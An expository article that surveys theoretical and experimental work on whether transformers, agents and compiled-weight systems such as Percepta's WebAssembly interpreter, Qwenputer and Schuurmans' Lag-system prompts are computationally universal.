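A proof in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows why very few steps add so little. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, the input is 1,000 tokens long, and the model may write ten tokens, about the logarithm of 1,000. There are then only 2^10 = 1,024 possible transcripts, and a circuit can include a separate checker for each. All the checkers work at once, each testing whether every token in its transcript is the one the model would have written, and the circuit outputs the answer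 from the transcript that passes. This adds only two layers of gates, so the computation stays inside TC0. If the model may write 1,000 tokens, there are 2^1,000 possible transcripts, too many for the circuit to check this way.

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what a transformer can compute when its transcript is longer, assuming a slightly generalised form of the usual normalisation layers. In the table, *n* is the length of the input.

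| Steps the model may write | What log-precision transformers can then compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to *n* | Everything a finite automaton can recognise, and nothing that needs more than linear memory |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |

The last row is exact because simulation works in both directions. A transformer can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine by writing about *t* tokens, and a computer can simulate *t* steps of a transformer in time that grows roughly with the squares of *t* and *n*.

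Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result by a different method in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They treat each written token as the output of one gate in a circuit. Attention fetches the values of the gates that feed into it, and the feed-forward part computes AND, OR or NOT. A transformer that writes *T* tokens can evaluate any circuit with *T* gates. They also trained small transformers on problems that seem to need many sequential steps, including the five-cup problem. Accuracy rose sharply when the models learned to write out the steps, especially in networks with few layers.

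Simulating a Turing machine at about one token per step is efficient by the standards of theory, but far too slow in practice. A laptop carries out a billion simple instructions in about a second. A model that writes 100 tokens a second would need 116 days to write out a billion steps.

### One set of weights for every program

Reading 1 allows the weights to depend on the program. Pérez and colleagues' construction gives a stronger result, because the machines it can simulate include Turing's universal machine. With the universal machine's rule table in its weights, the same network can run any program supplied in its input.

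Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* by constructing a single finite transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. The prompt lists the instructions of a simple two-tape machine, which the model then executes. A program that takes *t* steps on a Turing machine takes at most about *t* log *t* tokens, so using one network for all programs requires little extra computation compared with building a new one for each. The precision needed again grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. They chose the transformer's weights by hand, so the theorem does not imply that any existing chatbot will respond to such prompts this way.

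*Constant Bit-Size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) removes the need for growing precision. The proof replaces the log with a queue, which is held in the context window. At each step the network reads the oldest token and adds a new one at the other end. It never has to compute the head position from a long sum, so a fixed number of bits is enough. The window only has to be as long as the memory the program uses, so a program that runs for a billion steps on a thousand squares of tape needs a window of about a thousand tokens.

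The queue is slow, however, because changing one square in the middle requires the network to copy the entire tape from the front of the queue to the back. With a tape of 1,000 squares, each step of the Turing machine takes about 1,000 tokens. In a later paper, Li and Wang split the tape over several queues, so that each step takes on the order of *s*^c tokens for a tape of *s* squares. Extra heads and layers make the exponent *c* arbitrarily small. With *c* = 1/3, each step on a 1,000-square tape takes about 10 tokens, ignoring constant factors.

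### One fixed model or a growing family

Hessameddin Akhlaghpour objected to this whole line of work in a blog post, *Are Transformers Turing-Complete? A Good Disguise Is All You Need* (2024), and Cui and colleagues turned the objection into a formal argument. A Turing machine is one device that handles inputs of every length. A real language model has a fixed window and a fixed number of bits, so a proof that lets either grow with the input describes a different model for each length. Cui and colleagues call this a scaling family, as opposed to a fixed system. They reviewed 14 papers that claim Turing-completeness for transformers or simulate Turing machines with them. All 14 let the window grow, and only two, including Li and Wang's, kept the precision constant.

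The difference matters because a family can be much more powerful than any of its members. Cui and colleagues compare the transformer proofs to John Savage's 1972 theorem, which states that for any program and any input length, some circuit does the program's job at that length. Nobody concludes from this that a circuit is a universal computer. If we can choose a new device for each length without having to follow a rule, even uncomputable problems become solvable. For instance, the device for length *n* could store a single bit recording whether the *n*-th computer program ever halts, although no procedure could produce all of these devices.

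The objection applies to some proofs more than others. In Li, Liu and colleagues' construction, the numbers that mark each position contain the layout of the circuit, so a longer input requires new built-in information. In Pérez and colleagues' construction, the weights are the same at every length, and only the window and the number of digits grow. Li and Wang's construction comes closest to a laptop that needs more memory for a larger job, since only its memory grows. But a larger memory chip fits into the same laptop, whereas a language model is trained with a particular window and may work badly beyond it. Cui and colleagues are right that none of these theorems applies to a deployed model as it stands.

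### What the context manager adds

Cui and colleagues show that the computational power of a model that really is fixed depends on the context manager. They restrict this software to very simple operations, such as moving the window or adding a token to the end of a string, so that it cannot do the computing itself.

Suppose first that the system summarises its text when the window is full. The model writes a short summary, which replaces the old text, and the next part of the input comes in. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex CLI have a command that does this. Everything the system retains about the past must then fit in one window, so it has a finite number of possible states and is a finite automaton. It can recognise at most the regular languages, the patterns that a machine with fixed memory can check.

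A counting argument shows that the system cannot compare arbitrarily long strings. Suppose it has to read a string of bits and then decide whether a second string is identical. The window of 100,000 tokens in the earlier example has 10^500,000 possible contents. There are more strings of 1.7 million bits than that, so two different strings must produce the same summary. If the second string matches one of these two, the system will give the same answer whichever of them it read first, and in one case that answer will be wrong. The same argument rules out checking long palindromes or long sums. It applies only to systems that rely on summarising alone, and coding assistants can also save notes to files, which gives them more memory.

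In the next arrangement, the context manager keeps the whole text outside the model. At each step, the model reads the first few tokens and outputs one token, which the context manager adds to the end of the text before deleting the first token. Since each step adds one token and deletes one, the text never gets longer than the input. The system's memory is therefore proportional to the length of the input, and it cannot solve problems that need more. A user could make room by padding the input with blanks, but would have to know beforehand how many to add.

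Within that memory the system can do anything a Turing machine can. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) showed in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a rule system that reads two symbols and writes one can simulate every machine with linear memory. Each symbol stands for a square of the tape, a mark shows which square the machine's head is on, and each trip around the loop updates the squares near the mark. Cui and colleagues complete the argument by proving that a transformer with a two-token window can implement any table that assigns an output token to each pair of input tokens.

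Allowing the system to add up to two tokens per step removes the last restriction, because the text can grow when two tokens are added and only one is removed. Whenever the simulated machine moves past the end of its tape, the system inserts a blank, so its memory is unlimited and it can run any program. Schuurmans and colleagues proved this for rule systems of this type, called Lag systems, and used it in the demonstrations with trained models. An ordinary transformer writes only one token per run, and Cui and colleagues only sketch how a context manager could run it twice per step.

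| Context manager | Memory available | Power of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises when the window is full | One window | At most a finite automaton |
| Adds one token, deletes one | The length of the input | A Turing machine with linear memory |
| Adds up to two tokens, deletes one | Unlimited | Turing-complete |
| Lets the model read and write outside storage | Unlimited | Turing-complete |

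### Tools and agents

Access to a Python interpreter makes any such system trivially universal, since the model need only copy the user's program into it. Most current assistants have an interpreter, and it is by far the best way to run a computation because it is much faster than a chain of thought and doesn't make slips. However, universality achieved this way is no evidence that the transformer itself is a universal computer.

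An agent is a model in a loop with memory and tools, and most agents fall somewhere between the bare queue and the Python interpreter. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with single transformers. Its results for single transformers are negative. They are stronger than the usual remark that real models have finite windows, because they allow an unlimited window and any number of written steps. They apply to a standard design with softmax attention and rotary position encoding, which marks each token's position by rotating its vector.

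The argument for a transformer that stores numbers with a fixed number of digits uses inputs that repeat one piece, such as 1 + 1 + 1. Every extra "+ 1" changes the right answer. But the rounded position marks eventually start to repeat, and the smallest attention weights round to zero, so beyond some length the network can no longer give each sum its own answer. Basic arithmetic is therefore a computable task that this design cannot perform at every length, whatever its weights.

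Exact arithmetic doesn't fully repair it. Qiao and colleagues prove that if one token changes in an input of length *n*, the output of a transformer with *L* layers changes by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n},$$

where *C* depends on the network but not on the input. The reason is that softmax spreads its weight over all the tokens, so each one's share shrinks roughly as 1/*n*. Every further layer can win back only a logarithmic factor. For three layers, the fraction is 0.048 at a thousand tokens and 0.0002 at a million. Yet a single changed digit can alter the result of a calculation however long it is. At some length the network's preference for the right token over its nearest rival must fall below any margin one cares to set. A model that always picks the top token could in principle still be right, with exact arithmetic. A model that samples its tokens, as chatbots usually do, would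 often pick the wrong one.

The positive theorem is that for every Turing machine there is an agent that performs the same computation. The agent consists of two finite-precision transformers, one to choose each action and one to carry it out, together with a memory and some simple tools. The memory holds the long text, so neither transformer has to find one token among millions. The tools may be any functions that run in linear time. This condition is permissive, because one such function could advance a stored Turing machine by one step, and a loop around it would be universal with hardly any contribution from the transformers. The theorem therefore supports a claim about agents more than a claim about the models inside them.

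### Which transformers satisfy reading 1

By the standard set for reading 1, a proof that some computable task can't be done with any setting of the weights would count against that reading. Qiao and colleagues have given such a proof, while Pérez and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues, and Li and Wang have proved that suitable weights exist. These results are compatible because they concern different transformers. Hard attention doesn't dilute, so a single token can matter at any distance. Growing precision keeps distant positions distinguishable. Li and Wang use fixed precision, but their network has to find the far end of its window, so its position marks must match the window's length. Qiao and colleagues' proof concerns a fixed-precision network with none of these features.

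Reading 1 is therefore true of transformers as theorists usually idealise them, but false of the standard design when it has fixed precision and must keep everything in one growing window. It is true with fixed precision if an outside queue holds the text and the model sees only two tokens at a time, because no information is then diluted or lost to rounding.

That last version is the most secure but the least informative about transformers. The network only has to reproduce a finite table, and a printed list of the rules would do just as well. Even a very simple system can be Turing-complete if it has unlimited memory. Matthew Cook proved in 2004 that this is true of Rule 110, a row of cells that each turn on or off according to their own state and that of their two neighbours. The proofs are more informative about transformers when they specify how many tokens and bits a computation takes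 and how long a window it needs. They leave open whether training ever finds the required weights, but the constructions are explicit, so a programmer can write the weights down directly.

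## Computers written directly into a transformer's weights

Giannou and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, wrote a computer with only one instruction, called SUBLEQ, into a transformer's weights. SUBLEQ subtracts the number in one memory cell from the number in another and, if the result is zero or less, jumps to a given line of the program. This instruction alone is enough to write any program, given enough memory. The network's input is a grid of numbers, with columns for scratch space, memory and the program. One pass through the network carries out one instruction and produces an updated grid, which becomes the input to the next pass. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) proves that a looped network of 23 layers with no attention can do the same job.

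Other researchers wrote compilers, which translate a readable program into weights. In 2021 Weiss and colleagues designed RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what attention and feed-forward layers can do. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns RASP programs into working transformers. Interpretability researchers already know how these transformers work, so they can use them to check whether their tools find the right mechanisms. In 2024 Shaw and colleagues released ALTA, which adds loops, and used it to study cases in which a transformer can express an algorithm but does not learn it in training.

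Researchers can also use a compiler to test a proof by running it. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a compiler that turns Turing machines into ordinary PyTorch networks, and a program that checks each network's transcript on random machines and inputs. Two projects from 2026 went further and compiled processors that run ordinary software into transformer weights.

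### Percepta's interpreter

The first came from Percepta, a company that builds AI systems for large institutions. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer whose weights form an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that C and other languages compile to. The program goes into the prompt as tokens. The transformer then writes an append-only trace of the program's execution, like the log in the Turing machine proofs but for a practical instruction set.

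WebAssembly keeps its working values on a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end. This is how the network computes 3 + 5.

| Instruction | Stack depth before | What the network looks up | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push 3 | 0 | The 3 in the program | 3, depth +1 |
| Push 5 | 1 | The 5 in the program | 5, depth +1 |
| Add | 2 | Slots 1 and 2, which hold 3 and 5 | 8, depth −1 |
| Output | 1 | Slot 1, which now holds 8 | 8 as the result |

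The trace contains only the changes in depth, so the network recovers the current depth with an averaging attention head, much as the Turing machine constructions track the position on the tape. Before the last instruction, the depth is +1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Each instruction takes at most five tokens, four for the bytes of a value and one for the change in depth.

The network has seven layers, passes vectors of 36 numbers between them, and has 18 attention heads that work with two numbers each. In the code that Tzamos prints, the seven layers have 63,504 weights in total, about one two-thousandth as many as GPT-2 has.

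### Finding one memory slot

To read slot *i*, an attention head has to pick out the entry that wrote to slot *i* from everything in the trace. Percepta's method needs only two numbers per entry. An entry that writes to slot *j* gets the key (2*j*, −*j*²), and a lookup of slot *i* uses the query (*i*, 1). Attention multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products:

$$(i,1)\cdot(2j,-j^2)=2ij-j^2=i^2-(i-j)^2.$$

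The squared difference is zero when *j* = *i* and positive otherwise, so the correct slot always gets the highest score. For *i* = 3, the scores are as follows.

| Slot *j* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (0, 0) | (2, −1) | (4, −4) | (6, −9) | (8, −16) | (10, −25) |
| Score | 0 | 5 | 8 | **9** | 8 | 5 |

(A copy of the article in a public code repository prints the key without its minus sign. With that key, the head would always pick the highest slot number.)

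Slots 2 and 4 score only one point less than slot 3. Softmax attention would give slot 3 56% of the weight and blend in its neighbours, so Percepta uses hard attention. The formula also doesn't distinguish an old value from a new one in the same slot. In the example, the network writes 3 to slot 1 and later writes 8 there. The two entries have the same key, and Tzamos's rule for ties is to average them, which would give 5.5. A bonus that grows with position but stays below 1 would make the later entry win without favouring a wrong slot.

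Precision limits the number of slots, because the head has to distinguish *i*² from *i*² − 1. The common 32-bit format is exact for whole numbers up to about 16.8 million, so the head would start to fail to distinguish slots beyond about 4,000. With 64-bit numbers, the limit is about 95 million slots.

The two-number keys also make the lookup fast. Ordinary attention compares the query with every earlier entry, so each token takes longer to produce than the one before. In the table, though, the scores rise to a single peak and then fall. Software can find that peak among a million entries in about 20 comparisons by repeatedly halving the range. Percepta changed the program that runs the network so that it searches this way, using the convex hull of the keys (the outermost points when the keys are plotted on a plane).

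Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. At five tokens per instruction, that is more than 6,000 instructions per second, compared with roughly a billion for a laptop. Running a conventional Sudoku solver, the network correctly solved a famously difficult puzzle by Arto Inkala in under three minutes. Tzamos also reports 100% accuracy on benchmarks of hard Sudokus and contrasts this with trained networks, which tend to fail on them. The comparison is unfair because the trained networks had to find a method for solving Sudokus, while Percepta's network only had to execute one written by a programmer.

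### Compiled or trained?

Tzamos is unclear about where the weights came from. He writes that the prototype "learns an interpreter", and in the next sentence refers to "compilation machinery we built for generating those weights". It is much more likely that the weights were compiled, because Tzamos guarantees that the network will execute any correct program correctly, and training cannot provide such a guarantee. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, lists mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method, as part of how Percepta produced the weights. Sah also classes the result as a dedicated virtual machine, not a general language model. That seems right, since the demonstration involves no network trained on ordinary text.

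### A processor in front of Qwen

*Qwenputer* (Agrawal, 2026) adds a processor to a real language model, Qwen 3.5 4B, an open model from Alibaba with four billion weights. It places 11 new layers in front of the model's original 32. The new layers form a 32-bit processor for RISC-V, an instruction set that real chips use. A compiler set every weight in the new layers, and Qwen's own weights stayed the same.

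Percepta's network has to search an ever-longer trace, but Qwenputer has memory that it can overwrite. This is possible because Qwen 3.5 is not a pure transformer. Three of every four attention layers use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design in which each head carries a matrix of fixed size from one token to the next. A write-up on a Korean developers' forum, PyTorchKR's *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델* (2026), gives the rule for updating this matrix:

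$$S_t=\alpha S_{t-1}+\beta\,k\,(v-\alpha S_{t-1}^{\top}k)^{\top}.$$

Here *S* is the matrix, *v* is the new value and *k* is a key that determines where the value goes. The gate α sets how much of the old contents is kept, and the write strength β sets how far the stored value moves towards the new one. In ordinary use the contents fade and blend. With a gate of 0.9, for example, everything in the matrix would shrink to 35% of its size after ten tokens.

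Agrawal's compiler sets both α and β to 1 and uses keys with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each key selects one row. Suppose that row holds 1, 0, 1 and the new value is 0, 1, 1. The part in brackets is the new value minus the old one, −1, 1, 0, and adding it to the row gives 0, 1, 1. The other rows don't change because the key has a zero for each of them. A query of the same form reads the row back exactly.

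Each row stores one byte as separate bits. The registers and the program counter, which marks the current instruction, have heads of their own. Storing bits helps with rounding, because the 16-bit number format that Qwen uses has no way to write 257. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM2*, describe how the compiler for QwenPU, a successor to Qwenputer, makes exact yes-or-no decisions within that limit. It tests whether a whole number *z* has reached a threshold θ with two neurons:

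$$[z\ge\theta]=\mathrm{relu}(z-\theta+1)-\mathrm{relu}(z-\theta),$$

where relu turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone. Take θ = 10, the test for a carry in decimal addition. For 7 + 5 = 12 the neurons give 3 − 2 = 1, so there is a carry. For 4 + 5 = 9 they give 0 − 0 = 0. The answer is never anything in between, so there is no small error to pass on to the next step.

The processor runs as the model generates tokens. One kind of token specifies the memory row to write to, another carries the value, and a third ends the instruction. C programs need between 1.0 and 1.55 tokens per instruction. Agrawal reports that the processor passes the official RISC-V tests and has run 18 million instructions without an error, working from its own earlier outputs throughout. At the 3,200 tokens per second that OpenNET's *Qwenputer* (2026) gives for one mid-range graphics card, that run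 would take between 1.5 and 2.5 hours, compared with a fraction of a second on a laptop.

### The arithmetic scores

Alibaba trained Qwen to call outside tools in a fixed text format. Agrawal reused this format, so Qwen could operate the processor without further training. Qwen writes a call, the processor layers carry it out and write the response, and Qwen continues from there. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of arithmetic problems from DeepMind.

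| Test | Plain Qwen | Qwenputer | Qwen with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large divisions | 72.5 | 97.5 | 95 |
| Large multiplications | 55 | 97.5 | 100 |
| Longer chains of multiplication and division | 90 | 100 | 97.5 |

PyTorchKR notes that each set has only 40 questions, so one question is worth 2.5 points. Qwenputer and Qwen with Python differ by one question on every test, which is no real difference. On large multiplications, Qwenputer answers 17 more questions correctly than plain Qwen. Qwenputer's remaining errors probably come from Qwen, which has to turn each problem into a request and copy out the result.

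Agrawal's chart also includes a perfect score on NUPA, a test with long whole numbers. PyTorchKR traced that score to an earlier version of the project, which used a simpler processor called CHIP-8. *Qwenputerの中身をほどく* (technews, 2026) reports that in that version, plain Qwen sometimes did better than Qwen with the processor on long mixed expressions. With the processor available, Qwen tended to recheck results that were already exact, which could use up its token allowance.

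### Other compiled circuits

Others soon built on the idea. dbreunig, in *nesformer*, compiled an old Nintendo console's processor into a Qwen 3.5 model. QwenPU adds a unit for calculating with lists of numbers, and can run a small story-writing language model as a C program inside the larger one. Chawla and Dhiman report that this takes about 53,000 tokens of the larger model for each token of the small one.

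They cut this to one outer token per character by compiling the inner network directly, without a processor in between. For this, they trained a new story-writing model, constrained so that all its sums were small whole numbers that the outer model could reproduce exactly. The new model predicts text less well than the one QwenPU runs, at 1.145 bits per character against 0.894 (lower is better).

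Sah's system adds circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication to Qwen 3.5 4B and to IBM's Granite 4.2 3B. The circuits have a fixed depth and cannot loop, so they amount to a pocket calculator rather than a CPU, which is less than the paper's title suggests. Unlike the other projects, Sah's compares writing weights with training them. On 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits, the compiled circuits scored 99.17% in Granite and 100% in Qwen. After fine-tuning on 12,800 examples instead, Granite scored 42.2% and Qwen 61.7%. The fine-tuning lasted only 400 steps, and a longer run might have done much better. Granite's ten errors with the compiled circuit were caused by rounding, since they disappeared when the circuit ran with 32-bit numbers.

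### What hand-set weights can show

These systems implement reading 1, previously a theorem, as software that people can download. Percepta and Agrawal produced weights that execute instruction sets programmers already use, with each instruction taking a few tokens.

Percepta and Qwenputer don't conflict with the proof by Qiao and colleagues that a standard fixed-precision transformer must fail at some length, because neither system has the standard design. Percepta replaced softmax with hard attention, and Qwenputer keeps its data in recurrent layers. Qwenputer's memory still has a fixed size, so it is universal only in the sense that a laptop is, and Percepta's lookup eventually runs out of precision. *Loom* (2026) describes a third hand-built computer, which keeps its program and data in a fixed-size block and so avoids Percepta's growing trace.

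The long runs also show, as Tzamos argues, that writing one token at a time does not in itself prevent long, exact computation. A common argument to the contrary is that small errors must accumulate until the system goes wrong. If each instruction had even a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the probability of completing 18 million in a row would be about one in 66 million. Qwenputer completed them because its circuits produce exact zeros and ones at every step. When a trained model loses its place after a few hundred steps, the cause must be what it learned or how its particular design handles long inputs.

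None of this is evidence about what training on text produces, because text played no part in setting either processor's weights. The same compiler could put the same 11 layers in front of a Qwen with random weights, and the processor would run just as well, but Qwen would no longer send it sensible requests. In the demonstration, training supplied only Qwen's ability to decide when to request a calculation and to write the request.

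### Is the combined system "the language model"?

The argument for calling Qwenputer a language model is that it fits the usual definition. It is a single file of weights, made of the same kinds of layers as before, that takes in tokens and produces the next one. Early personal computers did fast decimal arithmetic on a separate chip, which Intel later built into the main processor. By the same reasoning, people say the later processors can do this arithmetic, even though the circuit used to be an add-on. Agrawal likewise insists that Qwenputer is "not a plugin, a tool or a sandbox".

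It still needs a small driver program, which loads the processor's basic software into memory before a run and keeps the execution tokens out of Qwen's layers. Qwen therefore does none of the calculation. It sends a request as text and gets a result back as text, as it would with Python, and the scores are about the same.

Tzamos argues that a model with a Python interpreter still cannot compute, just as people cannot fly and building aeroplanes only gives us a machine that flies for us. The same analogy counts against both systems. Agrawal's compiler built a machine that calculates for Qwen, and storing it in the same file does not change which part does the calculating. Technews likewise considers it a little crude to say that the language model has become a CPU. *CHIP-8 in ONNX* is a complete processor written in a standard file format for neural networks, and its description states, "This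 is not a machine-learning model."

What to call the file depends on the question. Someone choosing software to install can fairly call the whole file a language model with a computer in it. For the readings about trained models, "language model" has to mean the part that learned from text, which still gets only 22 of the 40 large multiplications right on its own.

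## Trained and untrained models made to run a universal rule set

Percepta and Agrawal chose weights to suit a program. Since 2023, Dale Schuurmans, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues have instead left a model's weights unchanged and looked for an input that makes the model behave as a universal machine. Their experiments are the main evidence on reading 2, the claim that a particular trained model, run in a loop with memory, can run any program.

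### Flan-U-PaLM with a dictionary for memory

All the experiments start from one small universal Turing machine, U15,2, which Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published in 2009. It has 15 states, named A to O, and two tape symbols, 0 and 1, so its rule table has 30 entries, one of which is a halt instruction. For example, if the machine reads a 1 in state C, it writes a 0, moves left and enters state E.

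Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, ran this machine with Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. A Python dictionary held the tape, the position of the head and 15 prompts, one for each state. At each step, a short program fetched the prompt for the current state, inserted the symbol under the head and sent the result to the model. The model replied with the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. The program extracted these by pattern matching and updated the dictionary.

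The model only had to recognise whether a condition was true and copy out the matching reply. The prompt for state A, for example, gives one reply (write 0, move right, go to B) and then a second (write 1, move right, go to A) to use if the symbol equals 1. The program has already inserted the symbol, so the condition reads either "if 0==1" or "if 1==1". State F does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, which leaves 29 distinct cases, and the model got all of them right.

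Each prompt also begins with 13 solved examples, all of which appear word for word among the 29 test cases. The model could copy the answers to those 13 from the prompt, and only the other 16 required it to follow the pattern with new strings. Even so, Schuurmans calls the model's behaviour brittle. Some other models failed, and Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably handle conditions with an "else". A universal machine with only six states would have been harder to use because its four symbols require three conditions per state.

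Schuurmans and his co-authors later conceded that the outside program weakens this result, because it kept track of the head's position, found the right tape square and selected the next prompt. They therefore looked for a design in which the outside code does almost nothing.

### Tag systems and Lag systems

The design they found derives from the tag systems that the logician Emil Post described in 1943. A tag system works on a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first symbol, appends a string that depends on that symbol, and deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front. If it deletes two symbols and its rule for *a* is to append *bc*, then *aaa* becomes *abc*. John Cocke and Marvin Minsky proved in 1964 that tag systems deleting two symbols at a time can be universal.

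Hao Wang introduced Lag systems in 1963. A Lag system reads several symbols from the front of a string but deletes only the first. The systems here read two symbols at a time, so they read each symbol twice, once with its left neighbour and once with its right.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) builds its universal system from small ones. The simplest moves a marker one place to the left. In the version below, the symbols are letters, and a capital shows where the marker is. The system reads two letters. If both are lower case, it appends a copy of the first. If the second is a capital, it appends the first as a capital. If the first is a capital, it appends that letter in lower case.

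| Step | String | Reads | Appends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b C d | a b | a |
| 2 | b C d a | b C | B |
| 3 | C d a B | C d | c |
| 4 | d a B c | d a | d |

The string is now a B c d. The letters are back in their original order, and the marker has moved from *c* to *b*. The marker's position is stored only in the string itself. These three kinds of rule expand to 3 × 16 = 48 separate rules, because there are 16 ways to pair four letters. A universal Lag system has about two thousand rules because its rules multiply in the same way.

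### From a Turing machine to a list of rules

To simulate a Turing machine, Schuurmans and colleagues give every symbol three parts: the content of one tape square, the machine's state if the head is on that square, and a marker if one is needed. Suppose the tape holds 1 1 0 and U15,2 is in state C on the second square. The Lag system's string is then

1, 1C, 0, #

where # marks the end of the tape used so far. On the first trip through the string, a rule turns 1C into a 0 that carries the new state, E, and a marker that means "move left". On the second trip, the system reads the 1 in front of this symbol together with the marker, so it attaches E to the 1. At the next step it strips the state and the marker from the 0. After eight steps the string is 1E, 0, 0, #, which is exactly what U15,2 should produce. A left move always takes 2*n* steps, where *n* is the number of symbols in the string.

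Right moves take far longer. Each appended symbol depends only on the old symbol and its right-hand neighbour, so information travels left through the string. A marker can reach the square on its right only by going almost all the way round. The system must also recognise when the marker has gone far enough, and for this it uses a fast marker and a slow one, which Schuurmans and colleagues compare to the second hand and minute hand of a clock. A right move takes

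$$n(n-1)^2+3n$$

steps. For *n* = 4 that is 48, compared with 8 for a left move. For *n* = 100 it is 980,400, compared with 200.

If the head moves right onto the end marker, one more kind of rule appends two symbols: a blank square and a new end marker. Only these rules lengthen the string.

Applying this method to U15,2 gave 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Schuurmans and colleagues found a prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. By 2026 Lewandowski and colleagues had reduced the system to 1,857 rules over 249 symbols and obtained the same result with Llama 4. Both studies represent each Lag symbol as a pair of tokens. The prompt contains the complete rule set (several copies for Gemini), followed by the two symbols at the front of the string. The model replies with one or two symbols, which the outside code appends to the string before moving the window forward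 by one symbol.

An automated search produced the prompt for Llama 4. The program tried a prompt, recorded which rules the model got wrong and revised the prompt using those errors, repeating this until none remained. The model's task is to find a pair of symbols in a long list and copy the entry beside it. Doing this 1,857 times without a mistake takes precision, but no single reply involves calculation.

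### Why one check of each rule is enough

Let *S* be the prompt, *E* the code that translates Lag symbols into tokens, and *M* the model. For every rule that turns the pair *s*₁*s*₂ into *t*, the researchers check that

$$M(S\,E(s_1)\,E(s_2))=E(t),$$

apart from a final stop token, which the outside code discards. (For the 14 rules with two output symbols, the right-hand side is a pair.)

The proof that the model can run any program then uses induction. Suppose that after some number of steps the model's string matches the Lag system's string. The model receives only the prompt and the first two symbols of the string. That pair is one of the 1,857 that the researchers checked, so the model appends the right symbol and the strings still match. Since they matched at the start, they match after every step, however long the run. The 249 symbols can form 62,001 pairs, but the other pairs never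 reach the front of the string while the machine is running.

A benchmark could not establish this, because it tests only a sample from an unlimited range of problems, and even a perfect score leaves the model's behaviour on the rest unknown. The researchers instead tested every input that the model will ever receive. The standard is also much stricter than a high average. A model that got 99.9% of the rules right would have about two wrong, and any program that used either of them would run incorrectly.

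The argument requires that the same input always produce the same output, so the researchers always take the model's most probable token and fix any random seeds. It also requires that the model see only two symbols at a time. An ordinary chat program shows the model the whole text so far, which would make almost every step a new input, and no finite number of checks could cover them all. The general definition of the procedure does coincide with ordinary decoding when the whole text fits in the context window, as Lewandowski and colleagues say, but in the demonstration they give Llama 4 two symbols at a time even though its window could hold many thousands. Their title, which calls universal computation "intrinsic to language model decoding", therefore overstates what they showed.

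The result still meets the standard for reading 2. A named model with unchanged weights carries out every rule of a universal machine. The surrounding code only moves a window and appends symbols, so it could not do the computing by itself.

### A lookup table can be universal

In these demonstrations, as in the proofs about two-token windows, the model only stands in for a finite table, which here has about two thousand entries. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that even a 4-gram model is enough if it may append two symbols when necessary. A 4-gram model is a table of how often sequences of four symbols occur in a text. Engineers used such tables, which consist almost purely of stored patterns, long before neural language models.

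Universality does not show whether a system has learned procedures or memorised answers, because a 4-gram model is just a pattern matcher and is universal in the same loop. This undermines the popular argument, made by Poggio and Buchet, that the transformer "isn't just a pattern matcher" because it is universal. In these experiments the general procedure comes from U15,2, which Neary and Woods designed and the researchers put into the prompt as a list.

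The best reply for Schuurmans and his colleagues is that every computer works this way. Any Turing machine has a finite rule table, and a clerk who follows a rule sheet carries out the procedure whether or not the clerk invented it. The researchers say explicitly that they are measuring computing power, and for that purpose it doesn't matter where the table came from. This reply is a good defence of reading 2, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim reading 5, that a successful model runs a general procedure it has learned.

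### How much of the universality comes from the model?

The model has no memory between calls, so all memory must be stored in the growing string, which works as a queue. Neither the model nor the queue is universal alone.

A similar question came up in 2007. Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica, had offered a prize for settling whether a certain Turing machine with two states and three symbols is universal. Alex Smith, a student at the University of Birmingham, won it with a 40-page proof that the machine is universal. But the proof requires an infinite tape filled in advance with a pattern that never repeats, and some computer scientists suspected that the pattern, rather than the machine, was responsible for the universality.

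Smith's defenders argued that the procedure for generating the pattern is too weak to be universal, so the universality must come from the machine. Pratt (2007), in *Simple Turing machines, Universality, Encodings, etc*, compared this to arguing that if *x* + *y* is infinite and *y* is finite, then *x* must be infinite. The argument works for numbers but not for machines. For example, a finite machine with one stack (a memory that gives access only to the top item) is not universal, but one with two stacks is. According to Gifford (2007), in *2,3 Turing machine proof controversy*, Pratt worried that the tape might amount to repeatedly running a machine with limited memory on longer and longer inputs. Smith replied that the pattern is very simple to compute, and that a definition of universality that excluded it would conflict with the word's ordinary meaning.

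The language model experiments avoid the problem of the infinite tape because they start with finite strings, which a fixed code translates one symbol at a time. In 2023, Schuurmans gave up an earlier plan to simulate Rule 110, the row of on-and-off cells, because it needs an endlessly repeating background.

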